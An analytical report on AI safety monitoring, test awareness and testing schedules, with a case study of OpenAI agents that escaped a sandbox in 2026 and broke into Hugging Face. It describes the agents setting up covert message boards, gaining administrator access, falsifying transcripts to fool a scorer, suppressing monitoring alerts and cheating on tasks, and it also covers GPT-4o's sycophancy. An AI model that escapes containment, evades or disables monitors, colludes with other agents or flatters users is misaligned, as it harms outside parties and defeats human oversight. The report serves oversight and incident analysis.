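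The forecasts depend on two main assumptions. The first is that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, which fails if attackers adapt to the model or customers find new uses for it. The second is that the line stays straight beyond the last measured point. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query can tilt it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but a company that tests 1,000 queries and expects ten million uses has to extend the line over four.

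Newer work mostly tries to measure these small probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely in the altered model, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but the method requires access to the model's internals. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a measurement on one version of a request is a poor guide to the others.

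*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It proposes scoring estimates in a way that accounts for the harm from both underestimates and overestimates. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources on a defined set of prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the model itself so that its worst cases are easier to forecast.

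### When most alerts are false

A developer can also monitor every use of a model instead of relying on a small sample. But if misbehaviour is rare enough, nearly all the alerts will be false alarms, even with a good monitor.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in one run out of 100,000, and a monitor catches 95 percent of bad runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones. In ten million runs there will be 100 bad ones, and the monitor will catch 95 of them. It will also flag about 100,000 of the 9,999,900 good runs. Only about one alert in a thousand will be real. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of bad runs the monitor catches and f the share of good runs it wrongly flags:

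share of alerts that are real = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

How often the agent misbehaves matters at least as much as the quality of the monitor. If it misbehaved as often as GPT-5.4 did calculator hacking, about once in 2,800 replies, only about one in 31 of the same monitor's alerts would be real. If one run in 100,000 were bad, the company would have to reduce wrong flags from 1 percent of good runs to about 0.001 percent for half the alerts to be real.

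At five minutes each, 100,000 alerts would take more than 8,000 hours to read. A reviewer who reads 50 a day would see a real one about once a month and get little practice at recognising it. Requiring staff to answer every alert would not make the real ones easier to find. Someone who closed every alert unread would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time, so a manager could not use accuracy to tell careful reviewers from those who had given up. The company could find out by secretly adding known bad runs to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

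A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it also recognises 95 percent of bad runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones:

| Checks | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 95 | about 100,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Plus an independent second check | 90 | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| Plus a second check that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 90 | about 50,000 | 1 in 560 |

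An independent second check reduces the number of alerts the company has to read from 100,000 to about 1,100, but raises its misses from 5 to about 10. If the second check were a similar AI model reading the same record, the result would probably be closer to the last row, because a harmless run that looks suspicious to one may look suspicious to the other. A check that uses different information, such as a search of the customer's files for the receipt, is more likely to be independent.

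### Weak elicitation

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester has not found a way to bring it out. Slatton's first attempt to make GPT-4 play chess could not show which was the case, and tests for dangerous skills have the same problem.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its model has a dangerous skill. If its test detects the skill in 90 percent of the models that have it, and never gives a false positive, a negative result reduces that chance to 9 percent. If the test detects the skill in only 20 percent of such models, a negative result reduces the chance only to 44 percent. To know which case applies, the company has to try the test on a model known to have the skill. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their tests detect the skill in them.

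The harness around a model can affect its score too. Suppose a developer has decided not to release any model that scores above 80 percent on a test of a dangerous skill. Its new model scores 60 percent with a standard harness and 95 percent with one that the developer designed for it.

The lower score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same harness. The higher score is more useful for judging what a model can do when people have prepared it well. In this example, a developer that used only the standard harness would release a model that exceeded the developer's own limit.

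The number of attempts matters in a similar way. A model that succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time will usually fail a single test, but it has a 79 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it, as Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of tests with real use suggested. It might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly at something it can do. It might also misbehave because it concludes that nothing real is at stake, so a test can overstate a problem as well as hide one.

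*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use when asked. It used 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For a random pair of one test record and one real-use record, a model that is guessing will rate the test as more test-like half the time. The 12 models did so between 76 and 89 percent of the time, and in each company's series the newest model did best.

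Weak elicitation affects these measurements too. Questions that brought out the ability in one model worked much worse with some others, so *EvalDetectBench* chose the best questions for each model. All the models also tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more like real use. A study that took its real conversations mostly from one company's models could therefore rank models wrongly.

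Williams and colleagues found an even larger difference with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It identified 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from standard tests as tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also misclassified 5.38 percent of real conversations as tests. If one conversation in a thousand were a test, only about one in 55 of the conversations it flagged would actually be a test. These false alarms would not protect the developer, because a model that behaved well whenever it classified a conversation as a test would still behave well in nearly every test and could misbehave in about 95 percent of real conversations.

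Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. Researchers usually study unprompted awareness by searching a model's chain of thought for statements that it is being tested, and their results vary widely. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) described an experimental OpenAI training run in which the measured rate of such statements rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in one set of tests. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models had rates below 5 percent in every condition.

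*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few such statements, but warns that they give only a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Tests differ so much that a rate from one can't be applied to another. A rise during training is more informative if researchers use the same tests throughout.

Models' awareness of being tested also makes it harder to tell whether a safety measure has worked. *The Evaluation Differential* describes research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, in which training reduced covert misbehaviour but made models more aware of their situation. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

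Models show less awareness of being tested when the tests are built from real conversations. In simulations of this kind by Williams and colleagues, all three measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. The difference was far larger for standard safety tests, where GPT-5.2 wrote that it was under evaluation in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of tests, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations.

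### Testing too seldom

Even a test that measures a model correctly can come too late. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It places AI systems on a scale of danger from 0 to 10, and the tests should detect when a system crosses a threshold at 5. As systems become more dangerous, they pass through the ranges that different tests cover, and each range has a detection rate k. If k is constant, the chance that the crossing is still undetected when a system is d units past the threshold is e^(−k × d).

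Bova and colleagues compare thorough testing, with k = 2, and sparse testing, with k = 0.5. They also consider what happens if k falls to 0.1 above a danger level of 6, perhaps because nobody has had the time or money to design harder tests. If danger rises by one unit per time step, the results are:

| Testing | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough throughout | under 0.01% | 0.5 steps |
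| Sparse throughout | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| Thorough up to level 6, then very sparse | 9% | just under 0.5 steps |
| Sparse up to level 6, then very sparse | 41% | 1.3 steps |

The average delay is shorter in the fourth row than in the second, even though the testing is worse, because the average leaves out crossings that the tests never detect. A developer that judged its testing by how quickly it had found past problems could therefore conclude that cutting the hardest tests had done no harm.

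An adequate testing schedule can become inadequate when progress speeds up, because the detection rate is per unit of danger, not per month. If a company's models improve twice as fast but it runs the same number of tests each month, it runs half as many tests per unit of progress. If that cuts the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.25, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises from 8 to 29 percent.

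Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, so the table can't be used to set a real schedule. Their model also assumes that danger lies on a single scale and that tests never give false alarms. More frequent testing would look less attractive if each extra test could produce a false alarm that someone had to investigate.

More recent measurements suggest that one test at launch is not enough. The AI Security Institute's results for two versions of Mythos Preview differed noticeably within about a month. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour week by week in the GPT-5 models already in use. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed when the next model replaced it. The researchers could not separate the causes, because OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those periods and people may have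 changed how they used the models.

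## The warnings before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble at least three times before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They investigated two of them and fixed a security hole, but the tests continued, and Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. Most public information about these warnings comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The company had an interest in presenting events favourably, but much of the report is embarrassing to OpenAI, and those parts are easier to believe.

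The attack grew out of a routine test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards turned off to find out the most its models could do. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and others on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

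### Three warnings

The trouble began during training on 12 May, weeks before the attack. An agent that needed a missing file left a note in an internal software repository, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the repository was serving as a message board. By 26 May some agents had also found a way to reach the internet. Around that date an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and other agents going online without permission. OpenAI does not name the team or say what the team concluded or whom it told.

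On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network via the repository. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert traced to one can seem already explained. Most alerts are also false when real trouble is rare. But the responders had established that this one was real, and they had found agents communicating through a channel nobody had set up for them. They correctly identified the source but seem to have misjudged how much it mattered.

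Responders also missed that the agents had gained administrator control of the repository the day before the alert. The agents kept that control for more than a week. Responders discovered the intrusion only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made the repository unavailable late the previous day. OpenAI then took the repository offline. Within a day or so, the company had blocked the weaknesses it knew about, put a rebuilt version into service and informed the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

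The security hole was repaired quickly, but the repair did not address the fact that the agents had been looking for a way out. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant, although the responders had found the board more than a week earlier, on 27 June.

On 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet again by a different route and started a new message board. Three days later they broke into Hugging Face.

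Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. It is less clear which decision would have prevented the attack. A short pause on 27 June probably would not have, since OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests in early July and the agents soon got out again through a previously unknown weakness. Pausing until somebody could explain why the agents were writing to each other would have been more likely to prevent it.

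The warning in May was perhaps the most valuable of the three. The research model was still in training while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels, and it thinks this probably made them more likely to do the same during the test. If someone had acted on the team's observation and closed the board in May, the model would have had less opportunity to learn to use such channels.

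### How OpenAI made the connection

The agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had exposed its data.

On 19 July OpenAI received another alert, this time because agents were breaking into its own infrastructure. The agents read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. At first nobody at OpenAI saw any link with Hugging Face. But on 20 July responders found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the logins after the attack and had found the name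 of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI shut down the tests and announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI therefore learned of the attack through an alert about the agents' actions against its internal systems. OpenAI says those actions played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Without them, it might have discovered the break-in even later, or heard about it from Hugging Face.

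California later sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* asserts that OpenAI claims to have become aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's technical report, however, says that the company's own responders found the first evidence and that Hugging Face confirmed it.

On either version, OpenAI did not understand what had happened until nine days after the breach began and seven days after it ended. According to Reuters reporting cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), Hugging Face had already contained the threat by then and the FBI knew about it. Forlini (2026) concluded in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it never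 alerted the researchers running the test. The record supports her conclusion, since the alerts that did arrive went to security staff and concerned strain and intrusion in OpenAI's own systems.

### What had changed during training

After the attack, OpenAI searched its models' chains of thought and actions in millions of past training and test runs. For one of the training runs behind the research model, it measured how often agents communicated without authorisation. The overall rate stayed about flat, but the rate of more serious communication, such as passing on data the agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

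A flat total can hide such a rise. Suppose that early in training, 1,000 runs in every million contain an unauthorised message, and five of these messages are serious. Later there are still 1,000, but 50 are serious. Someone who watches only the total will see no change, although serious cases have become ten times as common. To notice the rise, a developer has to sort the messages by severity as training goes on. OpenAI measured this only after the attack.

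Agents also probed their surroundings for weaknesses more often, especially when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken. They cheated more too. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and its creators had said that some might have no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also used the message board more when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

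The agent that wrote the first notes in May also had a task it could not complete, because a file was missing. Somebody who compared the two cases in June might have predicted that a test full of impossible tasks would lead more agents to look for a way out. But OpenAI found the pattern only when it investigated after the attack.

### Hindsight and the newer monitor

OpenAI has since expanded its use of automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and actions. It says the current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. The timing is plausible, because the agents had been back on the internet for about three days before they got into Hugging Face.

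The claim is still weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI got better at finding this kind of behaviour by studying this attack. The attack is therefore the one case its monitor should be almost certain to catch. OpenAI also does not report how many false alarms the monitor would have raised in the same period.

Paging staff also helps only if they act. On 27 June the on-call staff had two weeks' notice, far more than the extra day that OpenAI describes, but they let the test continue. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. That rule might have helped more in June than a better monitor.

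A fairer test uses a tool that existed before the attack. OpenAI's coding product has an optional mode in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. OpenAI applied this mode to some of the records from July and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The company calls these experiments preliminary and again gives no false alarm rate, but the results suggest that it already had the means to notice the attack and was not using them in its research tests.

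On 20 September, with newer safeguards in place, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. Detection had improved greatly since July, and most of the delay now came from deciding to stop the run.

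OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A monitor's record on past incidents is little evidence that it will catch the next one if agents can switch it off.

Hindsight also distorts judgements about the people involved. Anyone who reads about 27 June now knows which alert mattered, but the staff on duty had to deal with everything else that came in. OpenAI has not published how many other alerts there were. It concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

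That defence is reasonable for the decision in June but weaker for the decision to resume testing on 7 July. By then responders had proof that agents had taken over an internal system and stayed in it for over a week, and the company did not need to know what would happen later to ask why.

### Reading the agents' messages

OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the new message board. More than 50 joined within a few hours of the first message. By the end of 13 July, the agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

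The messages arrived at about nine a minute for five days. Reading them all at one minute each would take a person about seven months of full-time work. The three investigators also had around 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also warn that their data left out a small fraction of the relevant activity.

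The investigators' early mistakes show how hard the material was to interpret. "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the messages, and they took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was the name of an agent who was one of the main organisers. Their error had therefore hidden who was giving many of the instructions.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. They believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but the organisations have not published enough to reconcile them.

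Investigators also disagreed about the agents' goal. According to IBTimes UK, Hugging Face's team believed the agents were looking for material such as reference solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make it look as if they had found the answers honestly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to evade.

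Specialists with weeks to work and most of the records disagreed on this, so nobody on call in July could have been expected to understand the agents' plans in real time. But agents that were supposed to be isolated sent each other more than a thousand messages in a few hours, and that would have been reason enough to stop the test even if nobody understood their plans.

METR's work is the best outside evidence about the attack, but it does not cover how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings. The investigators focused on 7 to 13 July. The incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their remit, and they did not see the company's technical report before it was published.

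### The employees' e-mails

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in the *New York Times* article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives months before the attack. The employees were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI then added no further security measures.

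The reporters saw messages from the exchange, which are good evidence that the warning existed and reached people with the power to act on it. Nobody has established the same for the observation in May. The claim that nothing changed afterwards is less certain because it relies on employees who spoke anonymously. Executives read and answered the warning, so "ignored" is not quite accurate. If the account is accurate, they considered the request and chose to prioritise the release schedule, which is a more serious charge than overlooking an e-mail.

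The article gives no exact dates for the e-mails, so it is unclear whether the employees wrote before or after the message board appeared in May. They reportedly worried about monitoring in general. They were right about the weakness that later kept OpenAI from noticing the attack, but there is no sign that they predicted agents would work together to break into another company. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) supports their concern, reporting that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

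Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, according to the article in DT Next. He added that OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some of its AI development. He did not dispute the e-mails in the published parts of his reply. The *New York Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.

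Outsiders described a similar response to a warning that had nothing to do with the agents. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that its researchers had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, first objected to how they had done it, writing that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

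### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without enough safeguards or monitoring. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* shortly after the filing.

The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public by the time of the lawsuit. The Vietnamese newspaper SGGP gives the same two figures and credits NBC News.

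If both figures count the same kind of incident, OpenAI had kept more than 50 incidents from the public. They may count different kinds, and the public cannot check, because it has no list of the 80 incidents that OpenAI itself reported to the state and no definition of losing control. An agent briefly reaching a forbidden web page could count the same as the attack on Hugging Face, so the figure of 80 does not mean there were 80 successful cyberattacks. Still, it suggests that anyone who estimated the frequency of such incidents from public disclosures would have guessed far too low.

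California also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI's report supports "missed" for the leaders who did not know about the message board in early July. But on 27 June, staff saw the sign and decided that the test could continue. To show that they ignored a danger, the state would need records of what they understood at the time.

Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). This is persuasive if it means that agents which had escaped in May and June were likely to escape again, but less so if it means that someone should have foreseen a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents on one particular company. There were hints of that too, because agents in training had searched Hugging Face's website on 13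 May and posted material there on 26 May. But OpenAI reconstructed those events later and has not said whether anyone knew about them in time.

In a reply quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem and has cooperated with the attorney general. The state disputes that it cooperated, accusing it of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knows about and of responding to subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. KPBS reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If that is true, the two employees' e-mails may not be the only warnings of their kind.

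### How long discovery took

OpenAI is right that other companies have had similar incidents. According to the article in DT Next, Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. They have published less about when they found out. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the date of Anthropic's disclosure and traces the tests back to April.

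All dates in the table are in 2026. Where the first person to notice may not have been able to act, the table also gives the time it took the responsible leaders to notice.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Discoverer | Disclosure | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents' first message board | 12 May | About 26 May; leaders after 6 July | An internal team | 5 August | About 14 days; at least 55 days for leaders |
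| OpenAI: non-public data on Australian government websites (alleged) | June | Unknown | Unknown | By 16 November | Unknown |
| OpenAI: agents' control of the internal repository | 26 June | 5 July | OpenAI's responders | By 26 August | 9 days |
| OpenAI: breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face | 16 July | Up to 5 days for Hugging Face; 9 days for OpenAI |
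| OpenAI: break-in to its own infrastructure | 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI's security monitor | 5 August | Under a day |
| OpenAI: escape during a training run | 20 September | 20 September | OpenAI | Late September | Minutes; two more hours to stop the run |
| Anthropic: breaches of three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Unknown; at most about four months |
| Google: attack on outside systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By early October | Unknown |
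| Meta: attack on outside systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 26 August | Unknown |

Most of the rows are about OpenAI, partly because it has published the most dates, so the table cannot show which company detects problems fastest. The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered yet.

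## What developers gain and lose by heeding a warning

A developer that receives a warning can pause, which costs money even if nothing is wrong, or carry on, which may lead to far greater losses if something is. But much of the harm from a bad decision can fall on people outside the company. A warning may therefore be strong enough to justify a pause when everyone's losses are counted, but too weak to justify one when the company counts only its own, even if its managers calculate correctly.

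### How likely a problem has to be

Suppose a warning has a probability p of being real. If the developer pauses and there is no problem, the pause wastes C. If it carries on and there is a problem, it loses L more than it would have lost by pausing. On average, pausing wastes (1 − p) × C and carrying on loses p × L. Pausing is the cheaper choice when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

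p > C / (C + L)

This is a standard result in decision theory. If a needless pause costs 1 unit and an ignored problem costs 99, the threshold is 1 percent. If the developer would bear only 9 of the 99 units and outsiders the rest, its own threshold is 10 percent. Competition raises the threshold further, because a rival can win customers during the pause. So does the chance that nobody will trace the harm back to the developer:

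| Situation | C | L | Pause if a problem is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's losses count | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| The developer bears 9 of the 99 | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| A rival also gains from the pause | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Outsiders also trace only half of such harm to the developer | 3 | 4.5 | 40% |

In the earlier example of a monitor with an independent second check, about one alert in 12, or 8 percent, was real. If these costs applied to each alert, that rate would justify a pause when everyone's losses count, but not for a developer in any of the other three situations.

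Heeding a warning can slow a developer's research and disrupt its customers' work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to research from the security work that followed the attack on Hugging Face. The company estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that the new safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

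Developers also now face more serious consequences for ignoring a problem. By September, more than 15 American states had opened investigations into OpenAI over the attack, according to NPR. But the consequences are much milder for incidents that stay private. NPR also describes a group of OpenAI agents that turned a German website into a message board, starting in May. The outside researchers who discovered this wrote that OpenAI appeared to have known about it and never disclosed it. OpenAI did not respond to NPR's questions about the incident.

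This reasoning helps explain why developers support a coordinated slowdown. If every company paused at once, none would lose customers to the others, and the threshold in the third row would fall from 25 percent back to 10 percent. It would not fall to 1 percent, because outsiders would still bear most of the harm.

Incentives do not explain every bad decision. When OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue on 27 June, they would probably have lost very little by stopping that one run, so even a small chance of serious trouble would have been reason enough to stop it. They more likely misjudged the danger than weighed it against the company's profits.

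### Deadlines, proof and divided responsibility

The loss from delaying a launch is often easier to see than the probability or size of a possible harm, because the launch has a date and developers can only guess at the harm. Executives who answered the OpenAI employees' e-mails about monitoring pointed to the release schedule.

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that other OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with leaders and the board since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security.

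Most of these complaints were about spies and thieves, so they do not show that OpenAI ignored warnings about its models' behaviour. But one also applies to the models' behaviour. Three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where it tests models, and that employees often modified these tools for their own work. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly.

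Developers can also dismiss a warning more easily when the person who raises it has to prove it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a system that flags training environments (the artificial tasks and surroundings in which a model practises) that reward cheating or do not work properly. Human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss.

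OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts, announced on 18 August, puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the run stopped about two and a half hours after the alert about the sandbox escape on 20 September. That is about five times as long as the rule allows, unless the alert fell below the level at which the rule applies.

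Dividing responsibility can leave gaps between teams. Before the July attack, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, which were training runs and agents that its own staff used for work. It did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools. Anthropic likewise says that its security effort in the spring overlooked evaluations, especially those that other companies ran on its behalf. Claude models broke into real organisations during such evaluations.

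The person who understands a warning may also lack the power to act on it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This makes clear who is responsible for the final decision. But leaders can decide only on what they know about, and in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board.

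### What Vaughan found at NASA

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how an organisation can come to accept a danger without anyone intending to be reckless. She studied NASA's launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board, because rubber rings failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets and hot gas leaked through.

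Engineers had known since 1981 that hot gas sometimes damaged the rings, although the design did not allow for any damage. They investigated, found reasons to think that the joint still had a margin of safety, and formally accepted the risk. Later damage seemed less alarming because it resembled damage that earlier flights had survived. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way an organisation comes to treat repeated anomalies as acceptable. She had expected to find that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule, but concluded that they had largely followed the rules and that pressure to keep flying had influenced what they regarded as normal.

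On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the forecast cold. They feared that the boosters' O-rings would seal too slowly, but they had little data, and rings had also suffered damage on a warm day. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it after a private discussion. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when reviews normally required proof that a launch was safe.

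The closest parallel in AI is the break-ins by Anthropic's models. Anthropic's preliminary investigation attributed them to two faults. The models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in the documentation for earlier models. In a later assessment, it wrote that its pre-release checks had not revealed how severe the problem was. NASA's engineers had likewise known what kind of damage could occur but not how bad it could get.

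Familiarity can also make an anomaly seem less urgent. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told Axios that models' awareness of being tested, once science fiction, was now "just a daily fact" of the work. His remark does not establish that staff took the problem less seriously, because they can be used to it and still work hard to fix it.

The comparison is otherwise only an analogy. Vaughan could use NASA's archives and interviews to trace how the agency accepted the risk over several years. The public has no such record for any AI developer, and a single decision like the one on 27 June does not establish a pattern. NASA also had a specification for the joint, so its engineers knew that any damage was a departure from the design. Developers have written principles for how a model should behave, but nothing as exact. They can also withdraw a faulty model after release, as OpenAI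 did in 2025, whereas NASA could not call back a shuttle with a failing booster.

### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, even though some of its expert testers had misgivings. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

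The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's update generally did well on the standard test sets. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the update. But some of the experts who try out each model before launch reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI considered withholding the update but launched it because users had responded well.

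The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up ratings and the company had just trained the model partly to earn them. A model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well on such a test, and none of the standard test sets used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not part of the launch process.

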